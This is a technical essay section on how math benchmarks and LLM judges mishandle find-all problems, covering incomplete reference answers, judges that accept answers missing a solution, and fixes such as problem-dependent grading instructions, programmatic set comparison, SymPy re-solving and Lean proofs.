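Substituting the values in a math answer key into the problem exposes a wrong value but not a missing one. To notice that −2 is missing from the key for x² − x − 6 = 0, a reviewer has to solve the equation again. Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer who could test any candidate perfectly cannot certify a list as complete without testing everything outside it or having some other guarantee, such as knowing how many members the complete list has. A quadratic equation comes with such a guarantee because it has at most two roots, but the mn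 − 1 problem has no equally obvious one.

They also report data from a system that generated school test questions, in which an automated evaluator attributed 316 answer-key errors to omissions and 33 to wrong inclusions. But when it re-evaluated the same items, it repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts on questions of this type. The ratio therefore suggests that omissions were more common, but doesn't reliably show how much more common.

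### Finding a faulty reference and deciding what to do with it

The easiest check is to compute a few cases. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-written benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, describes a stored formula that disagreed with the values computed for small n. The reviewers replaced it. For the mn − 1 problem, a program that tries every m and n up to 10 finds (2, 9), which is missing from the reference. A program that stops at 8 finds only the four listed pairs, which would seem to confirm the reference, so, as with Yin's checks, finding nothing new does not prove that a list is complete.

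Solving the problem again takes more work but catches more mistakes. At the workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote out solutions to their own questions, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. The question writers later reviewed the questions that no model had solved. These are worth rechecking because a wrong reference can make every correct answer fail. But if weaker models happen to match an incomplete reference, the question counts as solved and this kind of review misses it.

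Models can do some of this checking. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested a procedure in which models check and revise answers to three problems from the benchmark AMO-Bench. Seven of the first answers were incomplete lists of integers. The procedure identified specific missing values in five of them and eventually produced the complete answer in four.

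One of its failures shows how a second solution can miss the same values as the first. The problem was to find all possible remainders when ⌊n!/((n + 1)(n + 2))⌋ is divided by 32, where the brackets mean rounding down. The reference answer has 16 values. A Qwen model listed 7, and a Python search over n = 1 to 50 raised the total to 11. A second check searched the same range, found the same 11 values and passed the answer. Both searches stopped just before n = 51, where the remainder is 28, a value not on the list.

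Maintainers of a large benchmark cannot solve every problem again, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models. Its 19 models each write 30 problems with answers, then try to solve one another's. An answer stands if every solver agrees with it. Otherwise, a verifier built on GPT-5.4 receives the problem, the original answer, and the solvers' different answers with their reasoning. The verifier first checks whether the problem has a unique, well-defined answer. If it does, the verifier picks the correct answer from the candidates and stores it as the new reference. If not, it drops the problem, which happened with 11 of the 570.

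This process corrected errors. For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem asking for the number of subsets of {1, 2, ..., 12} in which no two members differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It stored 199 as the answer, and the verifier replaced it with the correct value, 98. The choice of verifier made little difference. On 414 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the original verifier on whether to keep or drop the problem 97.5% of the time. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. In the two cases where their answers differed, each model was wrong once, and a vote over repeated attempts corrected both errors.

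Most of the compute goes to running several strong models on every problem and a verifier on the disputed ones, though benchmarks that already test many models have most of those answers anyway. On find-all problems, the method runs no check if all the solvers miss the same solution, because there is no disagreement. The verifier also picks from the existing candidates, so it can restore a missing solution only if some model found it. Xu and colleagues required each answer to be a single expression, so their agreement figures don't measure how well the verifier would handle lists. The method would still have flagged the mn − 1 problem, because GPT-5's answer differed from the reference.

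Once a check finds a fault, the maintainers can correct the reference or mark the problem as invalid. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark curated by mathematicians, excludes questions from its main set if they have no solution or no unique answer as stated, and reuses some of them to test whether a model will point out the flaw. Exclusion suits a badly worded question, but the mn − 1 problem is well posed and only its reference is wrong, so dropping it would lose a usable problem. Dropping problems can also bias the scores if maintainers investigate only those that a favoured model fails, because they will remove some of its failures but none of its undeserved passes.

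Correcting a reference changes the scores of models tested earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the original references, on which their published counts depend, and store each correction in a separate field with the evidence for it. Users of the data can then choose which version to grade against.

The same record can also label the list of solutions "all required" or "any one sufficient". Adding the label requires reading every problem once. It won't reveal missing solutions, but it identifies the problems where they would matter most. A list marked "all required" needs an argument that it is complete, while one marked "any one sufficient" can safely omit solutions as long as the judge may accept valid answers that are not on it.

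### Asking for one number instead

A benchmark can also avoid lists by asking for a single number that depends on all the solutions. "Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0" becomes "Find the sum of all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0". The answer is 3 + (−2) = 1. A model that found only the root 3 would answer 3, which even a simple string comparison would reject.

This works only if the missing solutions change the sum:

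| Equation | All roots | Correct sum | Roots the model found | Model's sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x − 6 = 0 | 3, −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | fails |
| x² − 3x = 0 | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| x³ − 5x² − 4x + 20 = 0 | 5, 2, −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | passes |

In the second row, the model may have divided both sides by x and lost the root 0, which is a common mistake. In the third, the two missing roots cancel. Leaving out solutions doesn't change the sum when the missing ones add up to zero.

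Other summaries miss different errors. The product stays the same if the missing solutions multiply to 1, and if the model has found the root 0, the product is 0 whatever else it missed. The number of solutions always changes if the only mistake is an omission, but a wrong extra value can make it correct again. Asking for both the number and the sum catches every answer whose only mistake is a missing solution, but it requires a two-part answer.

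Rewriting can also change what the problem tests. A model can work out the sum of the roots of x² − x − 6 = 0 from the coefficient of x, without finding either root. The reference also still needs checking, because a sum calculated from an incomplete list of solutions may be wrong, and a reviewer is less likely to notice the mistake without the list.

Questions are harder to design when there are infinitely many solutions. The pairs in the mn − 1 problem, for example, have no finite sum to ask for. One could ask for the value of (m² + n²)/(mn − 1), which is always 5, but a model that had found only the four listed pairs would also answer 5. It is better to ask how many pairs have both numbers no larger than 100. The correct answer is 12, while a model that had found only the four pairs would answer 4.

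## How judges come to accept an incomplete answer

A judge can accept a response that leaves out a solution even when the reference answer is complete. Suppose the problem is "Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0", the reference answer is "3, −2", and a tested model gives "3" as its final answer. The judge extracts that answer, compares it with the reference and outputs a verdict. The verdict should be "incorrect", but an error at any of these steps can change it to "correct".

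| Step | What the judge does | Why "3" passes |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | takes −2 from the working | the judge compares {3, −2} with the reference |
| Comparison | treats "3, −2" as a list of alternatives | 3 matches one of them |
| Comparison | substitutes 3 into the equation | 9 − 3 − 6 = 0, so 3 is a root |
| Verdict | notices that −2 is missing | the judge treats the omission as minor |

The verdict "correct" is the same in all four cases, so only the judge's written reasoning, if any, can suggest which error it made. Researchers have studied these errors mainly in related tasks, such as marking exam papers, checking logic programs and grading answers with several parts. Their results make it plausible that judges also make these errors on find-all problems, but do not show how often.

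### A root that appears only in the working

Models usually write out their working before the final answer. Here the working might factor the equation into (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 and state "x = 3 or x = −2", while the final box contains only 3. The response set R is still {3}, but a judge given the whole response may also count the −2 from the working.

A judge might count −2 because the model found it in the working, even though values there are often provisional. To solve √(x + 6) = x, for example, a model would square both sides and get the same quadratic as in the original problem, with roots 3 and −2. It would then have to discard −2, because √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2. The correct final answer is "3", and a judge that collected every value from the working would wrongly add −2. In the original problem, too, the model may have discarded −2 on purpose because it mistakenly believed that x had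 to be positive.

Liu and colleagues' grading rules are inconsistent about whether to credit answers that appear only in the working. They prompt the judge to compare only the final answer. Under one of their patterns, a response is correct if it answers every sub-question in its reasoning, even if it does not bring the answers together at the end. Under another, a response to a multi-part question is incorrect if it has a different number of final answers from the reference. A response that answers both parts of a question in the working but puts only the second answer in the box is therefore correct under the first pattern and incorrect under the second. Crediting the working makes some sense for sub-questions, because a model has usually finished the first before it starts the second, but it makes less sense for roots, which the model can still discard later.

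Correct working does not guarantee a correct final answer. One of the systems that Yin tested solved problems in parts and then combined the results. On one problem, it gave [−1, 1] instead of the correct interval, [0, 1]. Checks on the individual steps missed the error, but a check on the final answer caught it.

A judge can also work backwards, using the final answer to fill gaps in the working. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 exam solutions by high-school students and compared the scores with those of expert markers. In one problem, students had to find the angle B of a triangle, choose two conditions that determine the triangle uniquely, and compute its area. One student found B = π/3, wrote down b/sin B = 2√3 and a + c = 6, then stated that a = b = c = 3 "by the Law of Cosines" and gave the correct area.

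The student left out a short piece of algebra. The first equation gives b = 3. The law of cosines then gives 9 = a² + c² − ac = (a + c)² − 3ac = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9, and with a + c = 6 this forces a = c = 3. The student also didn't rule out the invalid condition or state that the triangle was unique. The expert gave the answer 9 points out of 14. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it all 14, with the justification that mentioning the law of cosines implied the student had done the step.

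The judge in this case filled in steps that follow from what the student wrote. A missing root is different, because −2 does not follow from "3". But a judge that grades the most charitable version of a response may still fill in the missing root, especially if that root appears a few lines above the boxed answer.

### Matching one value instead of the whole set

Once the judge has extracted "3" from the response, it has to check that 3 is in the reference answer, "3, −2", and that every solution in the reference is in the response. A judge that starts with the first check finds 3 in the reference and may stop there, without looking for −2 in the response.

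Stopping at the first match is right when the reference lists alternatives, as it does for a problem that asks for only one solution. Liu and colleagues' rules accept one of several listed answers unless the question requires them all, so the judge has to read the question to choose the right comparison. A judge that does not read or receive the question has to rely on the comma between 3 and −2, which does not show whether both values are required.

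Liu and colleagues also measured how well judges compare longer answers. Their test set, VerifierBench, started from more than 1.32 million responses by 53 models to questions in mathematics, science, general reasoning and factual knowledge. Three Qwen models judged the responses first, along with the matcher Math-Verify on some math datasets. The researchers dropped the responses these judges agreed on, which were probably easy to grade. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest with several prompts. Responses that got the same verdict with every prompt became training data for a grading model, and human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the others.

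The final test set has 2,817 responses, of which 1,092 are correct, 1,526 are incorrect and 199 are invalid (for example, because the text breaks off). The judges in the table below had to give a verdict without writing their reasoning. Each cell shows accuracy, with F1 in brackets.

| Judge | Multi-part answers | Sequences | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% (0.37) | 86.8% (0.35) | 80.0% (0.82) |
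| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% (0.45) | 88.3% (0.43) | 89.4% (0.91) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% (0.52) | 85.5% (0.54) | 85.4% (0.88) |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 93.6% (0.89) | 93.2% (0.75) | 96.2% (0.97) |

The three general models did much worse on multi-part answers than on multiple choice. On sequences, their accuracy is high but their F1 is low. GPT-4.1 was 88.3% accurate on 468 sequences, so it made about 55 errors. If F1 measures how well a judge finds the correct answers, as is usual, its score of 0.43 implies that it rightly accepted only about 21. Most of the sequences were probably wrong, so a judge could be highly accurate by rejecting nearly all of them. Neither figure separates false acceptances from false rejections.

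CompassVerifier-32B, the largest grading model that Liu and colleagues trained, did better than the general models on all three types. The researchers made sure that its training data did not overlap with the test set, but both came from the same pipeline, so its lead may be smaller on responses from other sources.

Multi-part answers and sequences differ from solution sets. One sequence question in VerifierBench asks for 17 words in alphabetical order. The response contains all 17 but puts "octennial" before "ocean", so it is wrong. Order does not matter in a solution set, where the usual error is a missing solution. A multi-part question usually shows how many answers it requires, but "Find all real x" does not. For all three types, the judge has to check every element, and the weak results on multi-part answers suggest that general models did not do this reliably when they had to answer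 immediately.

The annotators labelled most of the disputed responses incorrect, so Liu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may lean towards false acceptance. When judges disagree about a wrong response, at least one of them has falsely accepted it. But the proportion of disputed responses that are wrong also depends on how many of all the responses were wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and judges disagree on 10% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Of the 100 disputed responses, 70 will be wrong, even though the judges lean neither way.

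The selection also excludes some of the worst errors. If all the first judges accepted an incomplete answer, the researchers dropped the response because the judges agreed, and no person reviewed it. VerifierBench therefore gives no overall rate of false acceptance, either for all responses or for incomplete ones.

### Why substitution cannot reveal a missing solution

A judge given the problem may substitute 3 into the equation and accept the response because it works. Substitution doesn't show whether the answer is complete. For example, 3 also satisfies x − 3 = 0, where it is the only solution. A judge that relies on substitution alone gets the same result for both equations, so it has no basis for accepting "3" as complete for x − 3 = 0 and rejecting it as incomplete for the original equation.

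The same thing happened in Yin's example, where a substitution check passed a = 2 although a = 0 was also correct. We can construct a problem with these two solutions. Let f(x) = |x − a| + 1, and find all a for which the maximum of f on the interval from 0 to 2 is 3. If a = 2, then f(x) = 3 − x on this interval, and the maximum is 3, at x = 0. If a = 0, then f(x) = x + 1, and the maximum is again 3, at x = 2. The calculation for a = 2 doesn't involve a = 0, so doing it more carefully would not reveal the second solution.

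An incomplete answer can pass even when a computer checks a formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a stated claim, but Yin points out that a language model often writes the claim. A valid proof that 3 satisfies x² − x − 6 = 0 does not show whether −2 is also a solution. To show that an answer is complete, the proof has to establish that a real number x satisfies the equation if and only if x is one of the values in the answer, which is impossible for "3" alone because −2 also satisfies the equation.

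Yin presents the work as mainly conceptual. The argument about substitution follows from what substitution does, so it needs no experiment. The experimental part is small. Its math test had 20 problems and used models from one family. The full system, with its checks, solved 16, 15 and 13 of the problems in three runs, while the language model on its own solved all 20 every time. The example with a = 2 shows that the error can happen, but the test does not measure how often LLM judges substitute a value and stop there, because its checker was a program built on SymPy rather than an LLM.

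A judge with a complete reference doesn't need substitution on a find-all problem, because it can compare the two sets. The risk of accepting an incomplete answer is greatest when the judge is also instructed to accept valid answers that differ from the reference. Find-one problems need such an instruction, but if the judge applies it to a find-all problem, every incomplete answer qualifies, because every solution it lists is valid.

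### Judging completeness without a reference

A judge without a complete reference has to work out whether anything is missing. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a task of this kind. Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing logic problems as facts and rules. An answer set contains everything the facts and rules together require, and nothing they do not support.

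For example, suppose a program has the fact "Tweety is a bird" and the rule "a bird flies unless there is evidence that it does not". The answer set is {Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies}. If someone deletes the second statement, the remaining one is still true, but the set is no longer an answer set because the rule requires Tweety to fly. To notice that a statement is missing, a judge has to apply the rule, not just check the statement that remains.

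Ren and colleagues generated 1,000 test items, each with a program and a candidate set. The programs had about 16 rules and 14 facts on average, and the answer sets contained about 23 facts. Roughly half the candidates were real answer sets. The researchers made each of the others from a real answer set by deleting one fact, switching one between true and false, or adding an altered copy of one. Fourteen models had to classify each candidate as an answer set or not. Eight were general models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and six were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

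On average, the models misjudged 41% of the complete sets and 39% of the sets with a deleted fact. They made fewer errors on sets altered in other ways. Ren and colleagues call this a "completeness blind spot".

The models accepted 59% of the complete sets and 39% of the incomplete ones. A judge that could not tell them apart would accept both equally often, so the models did detect some of the omissions. They also rejected 41% of the complete sets, so leniency alone does not explain the errors. In one case, o3-mini rejected a valid set after misquoting a rule's negative conclusion as a positive one.

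The averages also combine models that performed very differently. On the whole task, with programs in symbolic form, GPT-4o had an F1 score (averaged over the two possible verdicts) of 0.52, close to what guessing would achieve, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.87. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer errors.

The 39% rate does not carry over to math grading, for two reasons. First, the deleted fact is part of a single solution, so the incomplete set resembles the response "x = 3" to a system of equations whose only solution is (3, 2), rather than the response "3" to the quadratic. A program can have several answer sets. With the rule "a bird flies or swims", for instance, Tweety's program has two, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety swims. A list with only one of these sets would be the counterpart of a missing root, but the models did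 not have to judge such lists. Second, the models had no reference, while a math judge with the reference "3, −2" can see the missing root without deriving anything.

The difficulty probably carries over to cases where a math judge has to derive the solutions itself, either because it has no reference or because it has to detect that the reference is faulty.

Another result from the same study is relevant to find-one problems. Checking a single proposed solution was only slightly harder when other solutions existed: the models' accuracy was 66% on programs with one answer set and 61% on programs with six. The number of solutions had a larger effect when the models had to find an answer set themselves. Their success rate fell from 26% on programs with two answer sets to 21% on programs with three.

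### Noticing the omission and excusing it

A judge may extract and compare the answers correctly, write that −2 is missing, and still output "correct". In two of the cases where Gemini 3 Pro graded students' work for Mao and colleagues, it found a serious mistake but barely penalised it.

In the first, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and the intervals where it increases, and prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 points out of 14, because it credited the later steps as correct work on the wrong function. It also wrote that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval. The expert gave 2 points because the later parts depended on the function the student got wrong.

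In the other case, the argument is missing a part. A sequence starts with t, and each later term equals three times the sum of all the terms before it, plus 1. Students had to find the t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. One student wrote out the first three terms, t, 3t + 1 and 12t + 4. In a geometric sequence, the square of the second term equals the product of the first and third, so (3t + 1)² = t(12t + 4). This gives t = 1 or t = −1/3. The student rejected −1/3 because it makes the second term zero, and answered t = 1.

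The value is correct, but three terms do not prove that the whole sequence is geometric. In the next part, the student also left the first term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both errors but deducted only one point for the incomplete proof. It gave 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave 5. Mao and colleagues conclude from these cases that the judge had more difficulty deciding how many points to deduct for errors than finding them.

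Gemini's score matched the expert's exactly on 37.7% of the students' solutions and differed by at least two points on 28.7%. When a second human marked 50 of the solutions, the two humans agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points. The researchers examined 64 of Gemini's large disagreements with the expert. In 26, Gemini and the expert disagreed about how heavily to penalise an error. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, a category that includes incomplete case analysis, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Mao and colleagues chose the individual cases as examples of large over-scoring, so they do not show how often a judge names an error and then excuses it.

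Gemini did better on solutions that other models had written to the same problems, with a difference of two points or more on only 12.8%. Math benchmarks grade model-written solutions, so the figures for students' work probably overstate the difficulty. The marking scale also matters. A judge with 14 points to award can treat a missing solution as minor and deduct one point. If it can only choose "correct" or "incorrect", it might pass the response because the omission seems minor, or it might be strict because there is no middle option. The exam scores do not show which is more likely.

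### Judges that reject complete answers

Some judges are not lenient about completeness. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina et al., 2026) examines judges' errors on a benchmark that tests whether assistants remember what users told them in long conversations. The benchmark has 1,543 questions in Russian, with English translations. The model POLLUX judged the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the English ones. Both could label an answer incorrect, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra details. The first two labels counted as a fail and the last two as a pass.

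A linguist classified the cases in which a judge's label differed from a human's, 77 for POLLUX and 96 for DeepSeek-R1. These are the ones that involve a confusion between complete and incomplete answers:

| Error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer labelled incomplete | 19 | 9 |
| Correct answer with extra details labelled incomplete | 13 | 1 |
| Incomplete answer labelled correct | 0 | 3 |
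| Incomplete answer labelled correct with extra details | 0 | 1 |

Both judges failed complete answers for incompleteness more often than they passed incomplete ones. This fits POLLUX's general strictness, since 37 of its 58 pass/fail errors failed an answer that should have passed. DeepSeek-R1 was lenient overall, and 36 of its 47 pass/fail errors passed an answer that should have failed. But the human had labelled 32 of those 36 answers incorrect and only four incomplete, so its leniency did not mainly come from overlooking omissions.

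One possible reason is that the judges had a label for incomplete answers, and its definition mentioned missing information. A judge that can only choose between "correct" and "incorrect" gets no such reminder. However, DeepSeek-R1 also applied the label to 30 answers that were wrong rather than incomplete. This did not change the pass rate, because both labels count as a fail, but a benchmark that reported incomplete answers separately would have counted too many of them.

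The table gives counts, not rates, and complete answers may have been far more common than incomplete ones. If a judge graded 1,000 complete answers and 20 incomplete ones, ten errors on the complete answers would be a 1% error rate, while four on the incomplete ones would be 20%. The judge would be much worse at catching omissions despite making fewer errors on incomplete answers. The questions also concern personal facts from conversations, such as what a user likes about a job, so the counts are weak evidence of how judges grade lists of roots.

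The linguist's review also bears on how far to trust a judge's written reasoning. In 21 of POLLUX's 77 errors, the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict did not agree with it. Shevtsova and colleagues do not treat these cases like the exam examples, in which the judge excused a fault it had noticed. In math grading, a judge could likewise write that −2 is missing and then output "correct" without having decided that the omission was minor.

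## Writing the judge's instructions and adding an exact check

The people who run a benchmark can reduce these errors by telling the judge how to treat a missing solution and by leaving part of the comparison to a program that checks every element. Published prompts contain rules about missing parts, but most suit only find-all problems.

### What published prompts require

Luong and colleagues forbid their judge from giving partial credit and tell it to mark an incomplete or partly incorrect answer as incorrect. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models to grade scientific answers, requires every part of a multi-part answer to match the reference. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same wording for a judge that can also run Python code. All three prompts include the problem as well as the reference answer and the answer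 being graded.

| Prompt | Answer with a missing part | Order of the parts | Another rule that affects solution sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | incorrect | free, except in an ordered tuple | the judge must try to prove the answers equal before it calls them different |
| Zheng and colleagues | incorrect | free unless specified | the label "incomplete" means that the text breaks off |
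| Feng and colleagues | incorrect | free unless specified | the judge need not check the domain of an expression |

The rules in the last column can cause trouble. Zheng and colleagues' judge has a separate label for invalid responses, which it can apply because a response is "incomplete". It might do this for the response "3" to a problem that asks for all solutions. The response would still fail, but a count of "incomplete" responses would then include both those that omit roots and those that stop mid-sentence.

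Feng and colleagues illustrate their rule on domains with examples about units, such as accepting 16 for 16 km. Applied literally, the rule also covers cases where the domain determines the solution set. For sin x = 0, a judge that ignored the domain would accept "x = kπ for every positive integer k" because it has the same expression as the correct answer, even though it leaves out 0 and the negative multiples of π.

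Luong and colleagues' instruction to look for a proof of equality makes sense when answers differ only in notation, since a hasty judge might mistake that difference for an error. But if an answer leaves out a root, the instruction could encourage the judge to read it charitably and fill in −2 from the working.

### Rules that nobody has tested separately

None of the three papers reports how often its judge fails an answer that leaves out one solution. The closest evidence is Luong and colleagues' comparison with human graders, in which the judge made one false acceptance among 275 wrong responses. But the researchers had rewritten many problems beforehand so that the answer would be a single number. One original problem asked for all integers m ≥ 2 with a certain property, and the answer was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such m there are up to 2000,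 and the answer is 1009 (999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2). A model that found only the odd numbers would answer 999, and the judge would reject it without having to check whether any solutions were missing.

Some find-all problems remained. One asks for all functions P that satisfy an equation, and its stored answer is "P(x) = −1, P(x) = x + 1". The rule about incomplete answers applies to these problems, but the rewriting probably made such cases rare in the sample of 800 responses.

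For a later benchmark, described in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) checked final answers as Luong and colleagues had, but used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The same model then checked each solution for "completeness", which here means that the argument has no gaps, not that the answer includes every valid solution. On 200 solutions, the two checks together were 93.5% accurate against GPT-5.4's judgments, after people had resolved the disagreements. That figure covers both checks combined, so it does not show how GPT-OSS-120B treats answers that leave out valid solutions.

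Zheng and colleagues compared two prompts but did not test this rule on its own. They graded the same responses with their own prompt and with one adapted from another grading model, xVerify. On a test set called VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 88.7% with their prompt and 75.4% with the xVerify one. On their own test set, however, GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate with the xVerify prompt, at 78.1% compared with 70.3%. The prompts differ in many ways, so these gaps in accuracy could have several causes.

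Under the alternative prompt, if a response contains several answers, the judge must consider whether later ones correct earlier ones and, if so, grade only the final one. This rule suits a response like "x = 4, no, x = 3". But if a response gives 3 in one box and −2 in the next, a judge could mistake −2 for a correction and reject a complete answer.

Zheng and colleagues' test set may contain some incomplete answers. To create hard cases, they had models rewrite reference answers in other forms. Their prompt gives [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1] as a rewriting of the interval [0, 1], although five points are not the whole interval. Human experts labelled the rewritten answers that went into the test set, so a judge could in principle be marked wrong for accepting an incomplete one. Zheng and colleagues report no separate accuracy for incomplete answers.

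Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that judges struggle with completeness. They collected 63,374 responses on which grading models disagreed, had Qwen3-32B assign each case to an error type, and used OpenAI's o3 to sort the errors into 15 categories. About 16% fell under "Incomplete Answer Error", the fourth-largest category. However, the responses came from many subjects, and the category combines missing solutions with unanswered parts of a question. It also does not separate judges that accepted incomplete answers from judges that rejected complete ones. The analysis identifies a common source of disagreement but does not test whether a strict prompt removes it.

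### Why a blanket ban fails on find-one problems

Suppose a judge follows a strict rule: every part of the reference must appear in the response, in any order, and any deviation from the reference is an error. On the running example, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Problem | Reference | Response | Strict verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | 3, −2 | 3 | incorrect | incorrect |
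| Find all real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | 3, −2 | −2, 3 | correct | correct |
| Find a real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | 3, −2 | 3 | incorrect | correct |
| Find a real x with x² − x − 6 = 0 | 3 | −2 | incorrect | correct |

The rule works when the problem asks for all roots. When the problem asks for one root, the judge rejects "3" only because the reference lists both. If the reference is shortened to "3", the judge will accept that response but reject "−2", which is also correct.

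In their prompt, Zheng and colleagues also ask the judge to analyze what the question requires. A judge could conclude from "a real x" that one root is enough, but it would then have to set aside the rule on partial matches. Feng and colleagues are stricter. If the reference contains several answers that are not equivalent, their judge can accept a response only if it matches all of them. Since 3 and −2 are different numbers, a response of "3" fails.

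Dropping the ban would bring back false acceptances on find-all problems. The rule has to depend on what each problem asks for.

### An instruction that depends on the problem

The instruction below assumes that the judge receives the problem, the response and the reference answer, preferably with a label such as "all required" or "any one sufficient".

1. State whether the problem requires all solutions, any one solution or a specific number of them. Use the label if there is one. Otherwise use the wording, and if the wording is unclear, assume that the problem requires all solutions.
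2. List each solution in the reference answer on its own line. Write out shorthand such as ±.
3. List each solution in the response's final answer in the same way. Do not add values that appear only in the working. If the response gives no final answer, output "incorrect" and stop.
4. Under "missing", write every reference solution that has no equivalent in the response. Under "extra", write every value in the response that has no equivalent in the reference. Write "none" if there are no such values.
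5. If the problem requires all solutions, output "correct" when nothing is missing or extra. Output "incomplete" when the response gives at least one solution, some are missing and nothing is extra. In every other case, output "incorrect".
6. If the problem requires one solution or a specific number, test each extra value against the conditions of the problem. Output "correct" if every value is valid and the response gives enough different solutions. Otherwise output "incorrect".

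For the response "3" and the reference "3, −2", the judge writes −2 under "missing" and "none" under "extra" in step 4. It then outputs "incomplete" if the problem asks for all real roots and "correct" if it asks for one. The response "3, 5" fails in both cases because 5 is not a root. If the problem asks for one root and the reference is "3", the judge lists the response "−2" as extra. It then substitutes −2 into the equation, gets 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, and accepts the answer.

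Step 4 matters most because it requires the judge to compare in both directions. A judge that stops after finding 3 in the reference has not yet filled in the "missing" line. Steps 5 and 6 also do not allow the judge to treat an omission as minor.

A program could produce the verdict in step 5. The judge would output the label and the two lists, and a few lines of code would apply the rule. This would prevent mismatches between a judge's reasoning and its verdict like those Shevtsova and colleagues found.

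The judge cannot list every solution when the solution set is infinite. Instead, it should write down both formulas and look for a value that only one of them produces. For example, if the reference is x = kπ and the response is x = 2kπ, where k is any integer, only the reference formula produces π. Failing to find such a value is weaker evidence that the answers match than a complete comparison of two short lists.

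Nobody has tested this instruction, and the evidence for its design is indirect. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compares ways of prompting judges on two sets of human-graded competition solutions. Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent, while giving it a structured sequence of steps often improved its agreement with the human grades. Zheng and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they wrote out some reasoning before the verdict.

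*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, found that changing the grading instructions had only a weak effect on the judges, and concluded that better prompts are not a sufficient fix. Instructions may work better for comparing two short lists, which takes less interpretation than deciding whether a proof is rigorous enough, but this has not been measured.

### Comparing the answers as sets

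When the reference and the submitted answer are both short lists of numbers, a program can compare them without a judge. It parses each into a set, then checks whether the sets are equal if the problem asks for all solutions, or whether the submitted answer is in the reference set if the problem asks for one. The second check is reliable only if the reference lists every valid answer.

The matcher Math-Verify makes this kind of comparison. According to its documentation, as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, it compares answers numerically and symbolically, supports sets and intervals, converts forms such as "x = 1" to 1, and treats a < 2 and 2 > a as the same condition.

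Parsing answers is harder than comparing them. The complete answer that Math-Verify rejected in *Hybrid Reinforcement* was spread over separate boxes. Models may write answers this way because they were told to, as Zheng and colleagues told theirs to do whenever a problem required several answers. If a response gives 3 and then −2 in separate boxes, a parser that reads only the last box will extract −2 and reject a complete answer. If it also reads only the last value of the reference, it will accept an incomplete answer that matches that value.

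Even when the parser reads everything, it needs the problem or a stored answer type to interpret notation such as "(−2, 3)", which could mean a pair of numbers or an interval.

These details can change scores a great deal. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in tests of Qwen3 base models on the MATH-500 benchmark, changing only the scoring program moved the reported accuracy by about 80 percentage points. For the 8B model, recognising equivalent expressions such as 0.5 and 1/2 accounted for about 18 points. Neither figure is specific to problems with several solutions, but a pipeline that misreads simple fractions will probably misread lists of solutions too.

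### Solving the equation again

Comparing a response with the reference cannot reveal a missing solution if the reference lacks it too. For some equations, a computer algebra program can find the solutions independently. SymPy's solveset function takes an equation, an unknown and a number system. Given x² − x − 6 = 0, the unknown x and the real numbers, it returns {−2, 3}. Checking both the response and the reference against this set shows whether either is missing a root.

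This check avoids the blind spot of substitution, but it has limits of its own:

- The number system must be right. By default, solveset works over the complex numbers, so it returns three solutions for x³ = 1 even if the problem asks only for real ones.
- Parameters can hide special cases. For ax = a, solveset divides by a and returns {1}, which misses the case a = 0.
- It cannot solve every equation. When it fails, it may return a set defined by the original equation, which is true but gives the grader nothing to compare.
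- Infinite families can appear in an unexpected form. For sin x = 0 over the real numbers, solveset returns the even and odd multiples of π as two families. A simple comparison may not recognise their union as x = kπ.

Someone also has to translate the problem into an equation, and many olympiad problems do not reduce to one that solveset can handle. For the mn − 1 problem, a program can at best compare a response's formula with the solutions it finds up to a bound, which again cannot prove that the formula gives every solution.

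A find-one problem needs only a program that tests the conditions, like those of Balunović and colleagues.

### Checking answers in a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof that an answer is complete, as long as the formal statement requires completeness. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different statement for each type of problem. For a find-one problem, the proof must show that the proposed value meets the conditions. For a find-all problem, it must show that the proposed set contains exactly the values that meet the conditions.

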